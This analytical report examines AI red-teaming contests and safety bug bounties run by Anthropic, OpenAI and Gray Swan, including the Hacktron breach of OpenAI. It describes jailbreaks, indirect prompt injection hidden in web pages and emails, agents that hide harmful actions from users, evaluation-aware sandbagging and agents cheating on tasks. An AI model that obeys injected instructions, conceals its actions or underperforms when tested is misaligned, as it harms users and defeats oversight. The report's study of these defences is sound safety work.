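| Classifiers | Model guarded | Testers' messages | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
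| One check on the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Newest version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The newest version looks almost four times as strong as the oldest, but testers attacked it much less. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 messages would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The chance of finding no jailbreak that answered all eight questions would be about 32%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between rounds. The newest classifiers are probably better, and they refuse very few harmless requests, but these counts alone aren't enough to show an improvement. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, but by the 3/T rule, the true rate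 could still be as high as about one every 580 hours.

A bounty can fail to find a universal jailbreak that exists. According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found one for the third system in the table, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. FAR.AI, which tested several versions of the classifiers, reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in Opus 4's safeguards and helped Anthropic reduce the risks.

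Anthropic's shorter public post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, leaves out that footnote. It also mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, presumably the one from February 2025, while the paper reports four. Someone who read only the post would get a better impression of the classifiers than someone who read the paper, though nothing in the post is clearly false.

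Independent testing provides some evidence that Anthropic's later safeguards are effective. In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked four companies' models with the same set of techniques and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 and estimated the cost at more than $14,000, but it jailbroke two competitors' models for less than $300. FAR.AI added that this was "not a certificate of safety", because it had tried only certain attacks.

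Testers in Anthropic's programme can publish little of what they learn. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak concerning biological threats, but must first sign an NDA. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers and models, or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic decides which reports to pay for at its "sole criteria and discretion".

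Secrecy makes sense for the questions and for working jailbreaks, but the NDA covers far more. It appears to bar testers from saying that Anthropic has left a serious jailbreak open for three months, even if they don't describe it. Project Zero publishes that kind of notice within about a week of a report. People outside the programme can report a universal jailbreak through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which also covers only biological threats.

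### Could a bad result have delayed a launch?

The February contest could not have delayed anything, because it tested a demonstration and no launch depended on it. But a bad enough result in the May bounty should have stopped the launch of Opus 4, because the ASL-3 standard requires tests showing that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent, dangerous help.

Anthropic did not publish how bad the result would have to be. In the safeguards report, it acknowledged that its standard had several reasonable interpretations and chose a mostly qualitative one, which required "significant obstacles" to the most likely attacks. It expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and considered this good enough. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who reviews such evidence before a launch, is an Anthropic official.

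A precise threshold would have had drawbacks. Four jailbreaks that engineers can fix in a day may matter less than one they can't fix at all, and a company that had promised not to launch if more than three were found might be tempted to call the fourth borderline. Anthropic could still have committed to publishing the number of jailbreaks found, their severity and the state of the repairs on launch day. Customers and governments could then have asked why it thought the model was ready.

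Very few people knew enough about the results to ask about them. Anthropic's staff knew the full results, and HackerOne, which ran the programme, presumably knew most of them. Each tester knew mainly about their own reports. Government institutes in the UK and the US also tested versions of the classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues don't attribute any particular findings to them. If the May results had persuaded Anthropic to postpone Opus 4, outsiders might never have learned the reason. If the results had been much worse and Anthropic had launched anyway, the public would have found out only from the company, or from a tester willing to risk breaking its rules. The same problem arose a year later, when Anthropic ran a bounty before it launched Claude Fable 5.

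## OpenAI's open contest and its standing bounty programmes

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a contest on a model that anyone could download and test without permission, whereas Anthropic's testers could attack its classifiers only through the company's own servers and on its terms. The bounties OpenAI has opened since then give outsiders less freedom. The public bounty excludes most jailbreaks, and a separate, private one pays for jailbreaks.

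### A contest on a model anyone could download

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, which people could download and run on their own computers. The same day, it opened a red-teaming challenge for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on the competition website Kaggle. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the model could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory, so contestants needed little equipment. OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000 each, for a total of $500,000, which was 50 times the prize fund at DEF CON in 2024.

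Each team could submit up to five previously undiscovered faults. According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a listing of the rules, teams had to describe how they found each fault and what threat it posed, and upload their findings to Kaggle as datasets so that others could reproduce them. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a post by MCML, a German research centre whose team did well, says the contest drew more than 5,900 participants and ranked over 600 entries.

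Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI. The others were Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Outsiders were the majority, and two of them worked for competitors, which had no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. The contest's official citation also lists Marks as a co-author, so OpenAI may not have written the task alone. But OpenAI hosted the contest, and the field is small enough that judges and developers often work together. Apollo Research later became one of OpenAI's official outside assessors. Even so, the judging was more independent than at DEF CON in 2024, and far more independent than in Anthropic's contest, which the company judged itself.

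Several successful entries exploited the way the model reasons about its rules before it answers. The MCML team found systemic weaknesses in safeguards that depend on such reasoning. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner picked as a favourite another entry from the closing symposium, which misled the model with made-up deliberations about an invented policy.

The same blogger, Nils Durner, won an honourable mention for showing that the model behaved inconsistently when it seemed to recognise a test. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Durner reports that the judges called this "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging". Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. If a model behaves differently under test, customers may learn little from a clean result in any contest or bounty about how the model will behave when they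 use it.

The winners also got publicity. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, announced its top-ten place in a press release that also promoted its product.

OpenAI is not known to have announced any change to its models because of the contest. It could not fix the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people had already downloaded, so the most it could do was warn their users and build a better successor. Outsiders could use the contestants' datasets to run the same tests on that successor and publish any difference in the results, as Raji and Buolamwini did with facial recognition software, and OpenAI could not stop them.

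### Who decides what counts as a risk

Two days after the contest opened, Jen Weedon, who had led red teaming at the games company Niantic, questioned its design in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025). Weedon welcomed OpenAI's invitation to outsiders but asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention.

OpenAI had asked for particular kinds of fault, such as models that deceive people, cheat on their goals, misuse tools or hide their abilities during tests. It put less emphasis on harms that content moderators deal with every day, including child sexual abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. OpenAI also wanted only new faults, so a serious fault that it had known about for a year and left alone would earn nothing. Weedon could not tell which faults OpenAI already knew about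 or whether it had done anything about them.

Weedon asked for a report explaining how OpenAI weighed different views, which risks it chose to reduce, and whether the findings led to changes or only to more documentation. Without such a report, outsiders could not tell real safety work from "a form of sophisticated accountability theater".

OpenAI did not control the testing of gpt-oss-20b. Someone who cared more about misinformation could download the model, test it for that and publish the results without entering the contest. Any prize fund also needs a focus, and unknown faults are a sensible one because known faults need repair more than discovery. Four of the judges came from outside OpenAI, and readers who disagreed with the verdicts could examine the evidence because the entries were reproducible.

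This answers much of the complaint about who sets the task and who can publish. But people who test the model on their own get no prize money, and OpenAI doesn't have to respond to them, so the company still influences which risks get studied. Weedon's request for a report on what OpenAI did with the findings is also still reasonable. OpenAI could easily have promised one before the contest, and it would have been useful even if OpenAI had used it to explain that some of the faults had no known fix.

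### Paying for faults that engineers can fix

OpenAI had run an ordinary security bounty since April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000. The programme excluded faults in its models' behaviour because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). The company asked people to report those through a separate form, without payment. It raised the top security reward to $100,000 when it published *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

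On 25 March 2026, OpenAI announced a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for faults that can cause harm but aren't conventional security holes. The programme focuses mainly on agents, AI systems that browse websites, read email or use other tools for a person (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it to trick the agent into leaking its user's data or doing something harmful. It also covers agents that misuse OpenAI's own website on a large scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its bans and its controls on automated accounts.

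Researchers can earn up to $7,500, but Arghire notes that OpenAI decides who gets paid and how much. The company's own staff also sort the reports. To qualify, a fault must have clear recommended steps to address it, because OpenAI "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are harmless ones, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find, and few people would want the company to pay for those. OpenAI may still reward other faults case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. A jailbreak that produced dangerous information might qualify, but a tester wouldn't know until after doing the work.

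Requiring that a fault be fixable makes sense for a maintenance programme, since engineers can then act on every report the developer pays for. But it works badly for accountability, because customers most need to hear about the faults a developer can't fix. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know about a kind of attack that works and has no fix. The original reason has also weakened since 2023, because Anthropic can now quickly retrain its classifiers against a reported jailbreak.

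### The 50% rule

For a hijacked agent to count, the attack must work at least half the time. This excludes some attacks that would be very effective in practice. Suppose a malicious web page hijacks 10% of the agents that read it. If 10,000 people send their agents to the page, about 1,000 of them will be victims, yet the report would fail the test. An attacker can also try the same person repeatedly. If one email has a 5% chance of hijacking an agent and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 emails succeeds is

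1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51.

OpenAI has a practical reason for the threshold. An engineer who tries an attack with a 50% success rate five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once, but an attack with a 5% success rate takes 59 tries to give a 95% chance. The same numbers apply when the engineer checks a fix. A company flooded with AI-written reports will also want claims it can check in minutes.

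But a computer can make 59 attempts without anyone watching, so the work saved probably matters less than the attacks the rule excludes. OpenAI's detailed rules seem more flexible than its announcement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique from June 2026, quotes them as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke. The critique recommends a much lower threshold, or even accepting a single case. But a single case would be hard to tell from an accident, and accepting one would invite many weak reports. Under a better rule, testers would submit a complete record of their attempts, and the threshold would be lower for attacks that could do more harm.

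### Six rewards

According to the critique, the Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six reports by June 2026, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The critique dates the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. A private phase would explain the difference, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention one.

Quinn recorded two rewards averaging $500 within days of the public launch, so the programme seems to have paid only four more in roughly the next three months. If the averages cover all six payments, OpenAI had spent about $2,000 on them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security bounty had rewarded 409 faults in its first three years, about 12 a month.

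According to the critique, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Few researchers may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Saving money seems an unlikely motive, since OpenAI had put up $500,000 for a single contest the year before. But low rewards could easily have kept skilled people away, since someone who receives $250 for two weeks' work on an attack earns about $3 an hour.

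The figures can't settle this because OpenAI has not said how many reports it received. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone was looking, while six from 6,000 would suggest either a huge number of bad reports or very strict judging. A list of rejected reports, with a one-sentence reason for each, would help outsiders tell which explanation is right. The critique recommends such a list partly so that researchers stop wasting time on faults that OpenAI won't pay for.

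One report that became public shows how much depends on the first review. Adam Uzonyi reported to OpenAI's bounty that ChatGPT had shown one user's private information to another. According to *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), OpenAI accepted the report, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000, but only after the original submissions had been closed and then reopened. Uzonyi blames a failure of triage and describes a "Hallucination–Breach Ambiguity Problem". Chatbots often invent plausible names and details, so a reader can't easily tell from a conversation alone whether the personal data in it is real. The person reporting a leak can't check it against OpenAI's records, as OpenAI can. This is only Uzonyi's side, and the reward shows that OpenAI did correct itself. But a less persistent reporter might have given up after the first rejection.

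Google's programme has similar limits. According to the same critique, it pays for reports of AI systems taking harmful actions on an attacker's behalf, leaking a user's data, helping with convincing phishing or letting someone steal a model, among other faults. It does not pay for jailbreaks or for false statements that a model makes up. The top reward, for the most serious faults in Google's most important products, is $20,000, compared with OpenAI's $7,500. Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks, but only through its private programme. A member of the public who finds a dangerous jailbreak in any of these companies' models therefore cannot count on being paid for it.

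### The biology bounty goes private for good

OpenAI does pay for one kind of jailbreak, the kind that gets past its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. This biology bounty began as a series of rounds with fixed dates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical risks. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000, but had five questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a program for writing software.

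On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned these rounds into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covered GPT-5.5 until 27 July and only GPT-5.6 after that. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign an NDA.

A permanent programme is better for safety than a series of contests. Researchers can test a new model without waiting for a round to open, and OpenAI no longer has a reason to ignore jailbreaks that arrive after a deadline. The larger reward should also attract more skilled people. But the scope still moves to the newest model, so a jailbreak found in GPT-5.5 in August would have earned nothing under these terms, even if customers were still using that model. OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about later changes in scope, but made no similar promise to the public.

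OpenAI also did not say in its July announcement whether anyone won the earlier rounds. Even if it published those results, readers would need to allow for the change in the task. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others. It would get answers to all ten questions about 11% of the time (0.8^10), but to all five questions about 33% of the time (0.8^5). A model could therefore be beaten more often in the second round without being any weaker.

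### What could be published without spreading a method

OpenAI has strong reasons to keep some of this secret. A published jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon might contribute to deaths, which fixing the model later could not undo. The model's answers could be as dangerous as the prompt. OpenAI also needs to keep its five questions private, or developers and testers could prepare for those alone, and the test would no longer show much about how the model handles other questions.

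The NDA goes further and covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". If a tester found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI disputed that it was universal, and it still worked three months later, the tester could not tell the public about the dispute or the delay. Disclosing those facts would help a customer or a legislator ask OpenAI for an explanation, without helping anyone build a weapon. Uber's hackers signed NDAs in a far worse case, but the effect on outsiders is similar because the people who know about the fault are not free to mention it.

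Most of what outsiders need for judging the programme is of little use to an attacker:

| Information | Use to an attacker | When OpenAI could release it |
|---|---|---|
| Working prompts and the model's answers | High | Never to the public, but at once to an independent checker |
| The test questions | Moderate to high | Never to the public, though it could name the general field |
| Number of testers and hours they worked | Almost none | At the end of each quarter |
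| Number of jailbreaks, with the model and how many questions each answered | Low | After a repair, or after a fixed period without one |
| Time taken to repair each jailbreak | Low | After the repair |
| Reports that OpenAI rejected, by reason | Low | At the end of each quarter |

A count of jailbreaks is hard to interpret without the number of hours spent testing. Three jailbreaks from five testers in a weekend would be alarming, whereas three from 500 testers in a year might be reassuring.

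Publishing even a count carries some risk. If OpenAI announced that a universal jailbreak for its current model had gone unrepaired for 60 days, criminals would know that searching for one was worth their time. But they know most of this already, because a company that offers $50,000 for a jailbreak evidently thinks one may exist. A short delay would reduce the risk further. The prospect of a notice might also push OpenAI to repair the fault before the notice was due, as Project Zero's deadlines seem to have done with software vendors.

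A harder problem is that publishing the count would give OpenAI a reason to keep it low. The company decides whether a jailbreak is universal, so it could classify a successful one as partial. An independent checker would need to see both rejected and accepted reports and be free to publish its own count. A government testing institute could do this, since it already handles dangerous information, but the unpublished Arlington report shows the risk of relying on a single agency.

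OpenAI already accepts publication of findings in other parts of its work. For ordinary security faults, it has promised a public page that lists confirmed vulnerabilities and credits finders who want credit. In November 2026, it announced that Apollo Research and three other organisations would assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, publishing results and observing disclosure periods. Those assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and probably see more sensitive material than a bounty tester does. If OpenAI can agree publication terms with them, it could offer testers in its biology bounty at least the right to announce, after a fixed time, that a fault has not been fixed.

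### How Hacktron got in

OpenAI's security bounty had its most public test in the summer of 2026. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a small security company in India, had been looking for weaknesses in leading AI companies. They noticed that people could use their OpenAI accounts to log in to OpenAI's help forum, which was hosted by another company, Discourse. They suspected that someone who controlled the forum could reach those accounts.

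On 25 July they combined a fault in the forum's image processing with one in OpenAI's login system to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, through which they could reach OpenAI's internal code. The attack took less than 72 hours from the first discovery, according to Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They used Anthropic's AI models, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

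The three reported the fault through Bugcrowd, the platform that runs OpenAI's bounty, within about five hours of getting into the forum. Later that day they proposed a harmless change to the internal code to prove they had access, added this to their report and messaged friends at OpenAI, then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix roughly 14 hours after the first submission. The three separately told Discourse, which had a fix ready two days later and published a warning to its other customers the day after that.

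OpenAI paid $6,500 on 1 September. It said that its rules had explicitly excluded testing on the forum and that the payment was for the fault on its own side, "not the actions against Discourse". Hacktron published its account on 13 September and left out a link at OpenAI's request.

OpenAI had a good reason for the exclusion, since it can't give strangers permission to break into another company's servers. But the danger came from the connection between the two companies, and a tester who stayed within OpenAI's scope could not have shown how far that danger extended. Hacktron took a legal risk to show it. OpenAI chose to pay, but another company might have called the police. The appeals court in the Uber case had not decided whether even a bounty's published rules authorise a tester's access in advance.

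The repair was very fast, and Jaiswal and colleagues praised OpenAI's attention to detail. It's hard to know how much their friends at the company helped. Uzonyi, who reported a leak and mentioned no such contacts, had to get closed submissions reopened. But the faults also differed, and a change in OpenAI's own code is much clearer proof than a puzzling chatbot answer.

### Whether the breach changed OpenAI's programmes

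OpenAI raised its security rewards at the start of November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical faults more than quadrupled on average. The highest basic reward stayed at $100,000, but new bonuses for good reports and loyal researchers could bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also promised to top up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. Hacktron had received its $6,500 about two months earlier, so it did not qualify for a top-up.

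Given the timing, Hacktron and the embarrassing story on national news may well have contributed to the increase, but OpenAI had other reasons to raise its rewards. Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, linked the higher rewards to growing worry about attacks that use AI. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal effort in which more than 250 people used the company's own models to find and repair faults. If AI makes faults easier to find, a company has to pay more to hear about them before a criminal uses them, whether or not anyone has embarrassed it. OpenAI is not known to have credited Hacktron with the change.

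The evidence for a link with the November Hacktron partnership is better. OpenAI announced two partnerships that month. On 2 November, it said that a company called Cathedral would join its next internal search for weaknesses. On 6 November, it announced separate work with Hacktron, which would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron had broken in through such a connection, so OpenAI very probably hired the firm because of what it had shown in July.

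The partnership lets Hacktron test an area that the bounty had excluded, which should make OpenAI's systems safer. It may also make Hacktron less useful to everyone else. When Hacktron described OpenAI's weaknesses publicly in September, it had little to lose beyond a $6,500 reward it had already received. If it finds something worse as OpenAI's partner, it will have to consider its client before publishing.

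## Gray Swan's contests, run by a third party on several companies' models

Since 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has sold testing and protection to AI companies while running public contests that compare those companies' models. Hacktron, by contrast, attacked OpenAI as an outsider before becoming its partner. Gray Swan counted 631 participants in its first contest, in September and October 2024, who attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. By December 2026 it had held 19 contests, tested 147 models and paid out more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results.

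### One task for many models

When a developer runs a contest on its own model, readers can't tell whether a competitor's model would have done better. Gray Swan hosts the attacks on its own platform, the Arena, gives every model the same tasks, and scores all attacks the same way. It hides the models' names from contestants so that nobody can go easy on a favourite company. It then publishes the results by name, whereas the eight companies at DEF CON in 2023 stayed anonymous even after the results came out.

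Developers and governments pay much of the cost of these contests. The sponsors of the spring 2025 contest included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers also help design some of the tasks and receive data they can use to fix their models.

After a contest in late 2025, Gray Swan gave each partner company all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got the full dataset. Everyone else got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on an open-weight model but on none of the closed ones. Outsiders can ask Gray Swan to test a model against the full benchmark, but they can't run that test themselves. This withholds working attacks from criminals. It also gives Gray Swan a valuable private collection of contestants' attacks, which it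 uses in its other tests.

### 1.8 million attempts in a month

The spring 2025 contest ran from 8 March to 6 April and tested AI agents in 44 simulated jobs. In one, a medical clerk had to keep patients' records private, and in another, a sales agent was not allowed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break such rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had listed.

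AI judges scored the entries first, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to experts at the UK institute, which coordinated the judging with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Contestants could therefore take a dispute to someone other than the developer, which they could not do in Anthropic's contest a month earlier.

Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 of the $171,800 prize fund for people who caught models refusing harmless requests. This gave contestants a reason to expose any developer that had tightened its filters for the contest.

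Attackers did best when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email. These indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. Anthropic's Claude models were the hardest to break, but the differences between models shrank with repeated attempts. Zou and colleagues ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, while ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. A customer comparing single-attempt results might therefore see a large gap between two models that would both fail under repeated attacks.

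The 19 models included all the contest's publicly available models and at least two that were not in the contest, so at least five of the contest's 22 models were missing. Several contest models had not yet been released, which probably explains the gap. There is a good argument for leaving such models out, because a developer may still fix them before release. But it also means that a developer can learn from a contest that its next model is weak without its customers finding out.

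### Naming the best and the worst

The late 2025 contest tested only indirect prompt injection, the hidden instructions that had worked best in the spring. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge then scored how well the agent's final answer concealed it, from 0 to 10. The organisers kept the pass mark of 7 from earlier contests.

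Contestants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one on every model. Afterwards, the organisers chose 2,679 of these attacks and tried them on all the models and on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The table shows four of the results.

| Model | Developer | Attempts that succeeded in the contest | Selected attacks that succeeded afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 2.5% |
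| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Moonshot | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | not in the contest | 16% |

The ranking is informative, but it depends on the organisers' choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly when it operated a computer by looking at screenshots, where attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time. Without those tasks it would still have come last, but by much less. The organisers also switched off most models' extended reasoning to make the comparison fairer, so customers who leave it on are using a somewhat different product from the one tested. Contestants could see the whole conversation they were trying to hijack, which a real attacker usually can't.

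Contestants chose which models to attack, so one model might have faced better attackers than another. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. But the attackers' skill could still have differed between models, since a few people produced a large share of the successful attacks.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt. CAISI is part of NIST, which never released the Arlington report. This time Gray Swan and its co-authors published the findings themselves, so the public did not have to wait for NIST.

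### Whether later models did better

Developers cite these contests when they describe their own models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) discusses the prompt-injection contests and lists one round in late 2025 and five more by August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues note that Anthropic has used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, to evaluate its models. But citing a result is voluntary, and with so many rounds in a year, a developer could cite only its best result.

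The best evidence of progress on identical tasks is the fall from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because some of the selected attacks were in the set precisely because they had beaten it. The organisers took up to nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose there were 369 and all of them worked again. Leaving them out would lower the older model's failure rate to

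(0.45 × 2,679 − 369) / (2,679 − 369) ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. The newer model's rate on the remaining attacks could be at most about 19%. So Gemini 3 Pro really was better at resisting this set of attacks. Whether it would resist people who adapted their attacks to it is another matter, because nobody had designed any of these attacks for it.

Even if a model really improved, that doesn't show the contest was the cause. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, in the same quarter as the contest, so it had little or no time to train the model on the results. Google's own testing is a more likely explanation. Similarly, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to finish a task, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan launched the tracker in December 2026, two weeks after Google released Gemini 4 Neon, so bad publicity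 from the tracker can't have caused the difference.

Comparisons between contests are even less reliable. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% for the spring 2025 contest, while the late 2025 figures work out at 3.2%. It looks as if models became four times as safe in under a year. But the first figure counts user sessions and the second counts attempts. Dividing successes by attempts in both contests gives

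62,000 / 1,800,000 ≈ 3.4% and 8,648 / 271,588 ≈ 3.2%,

which is almost no change. The tasks and models were different too, so this doesn't show that models stood still either.

Gray Swan could test what its contests achieve by giving each developer a random half of the successful attacks on its model, withholding the other half for a few months, and then trying both halves on the developer's next model. If that model resisted the disclosed attacks better than the withheld ones, the disclosure very probably helped. The experiment would miss repairs that worked equally well against both halves, and it would temporarily leave developers unaware of some attacks. Gray Swan could reduce that danger by disclosing the most serious attacks immediately.

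### The relaunch of October 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, over seven times the prize fund of the late 2025 contest. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Reflection AI also entered its model, Beam, so it helped pay for a contest that tested its own product.

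Agents are more dangerous to test than chatbots, and the rules account for this. Contestants work in simulated environments, and Gray Swan watches for agents that try to break out. A person must direct each agent under test. Anyone who ignores an agent doing something it shouldn't is banned from that contest and later ones.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and setting up an attack now takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to keep people like that involved.

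Gray Swan also invites the best contestants to join its professional testing work. It runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and the testers there sign NDAs. This makes commercial sense because public contests are a good way to find talent. But the people who become best at breaking models in public may then do their most important work where they can't talk about it.

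Before the relaunch, Gray Swan is not known to have promised to publish the contest's results by a particular date. Its tracker partly makes such a promise, since Gray Swan commits there to running its benchmarks on each new release and publishing every result. The tracker also lists the best and worst models in a later contest, held from 16 to 27 November. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the worst, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

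### A judge paid by the companies it compares

Gray Swan has a conflict of interest with several clients at once. Like an accounting firm paid by the company it audits, it may lose a client if its report is too harsh. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and describes Gray Swan as trusted by every major frontier lab. The company's *Test Safety at Scale* markets the Arena as a place where developers can test models before launch.

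The personal connections are close too. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan and was a senior author of the late 2025 study, is also on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Seventeen of that study's 31 authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whose models it ranked.

Gray Swan would have trouble qualifying as independent by the standards other evaluators have proposed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the AI companies they assess. The letter is about evaluators who work inside those companies, but the reason for the condition applies equally to a contest host. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the relaunch, similarly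 proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Whether Gray Swan meets that test depends on how much of its income comes from each developer, which it is not known to have disclosed.

The hope of future work may influence evaluators more than money already paid. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's detailed standard for evaluators partly because it can't stop them worrying about whether a company will invite them back. Gray Swan needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models and run private arenas, so a developer that disliked its ranking could withhold that cooperation without breaking any contract.

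Gray Swan also has an opposing interest. It sells Cygnal, a product that monitors and protects AI systems while they run, and a contest in which every model fails is good advertising for it. The two interests don't cancel out, because a biased host could rank its clients too favorably and still exaggerate the overall danger to attract buyers.

Gray Swan responds that its procedures keep the results fair. When it announced the spring 2025 contest, in *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, it promised "neutral judging" by the UK institute and automated judges. It also hides the models' names from contestants and has published an independence policy with the tracker.

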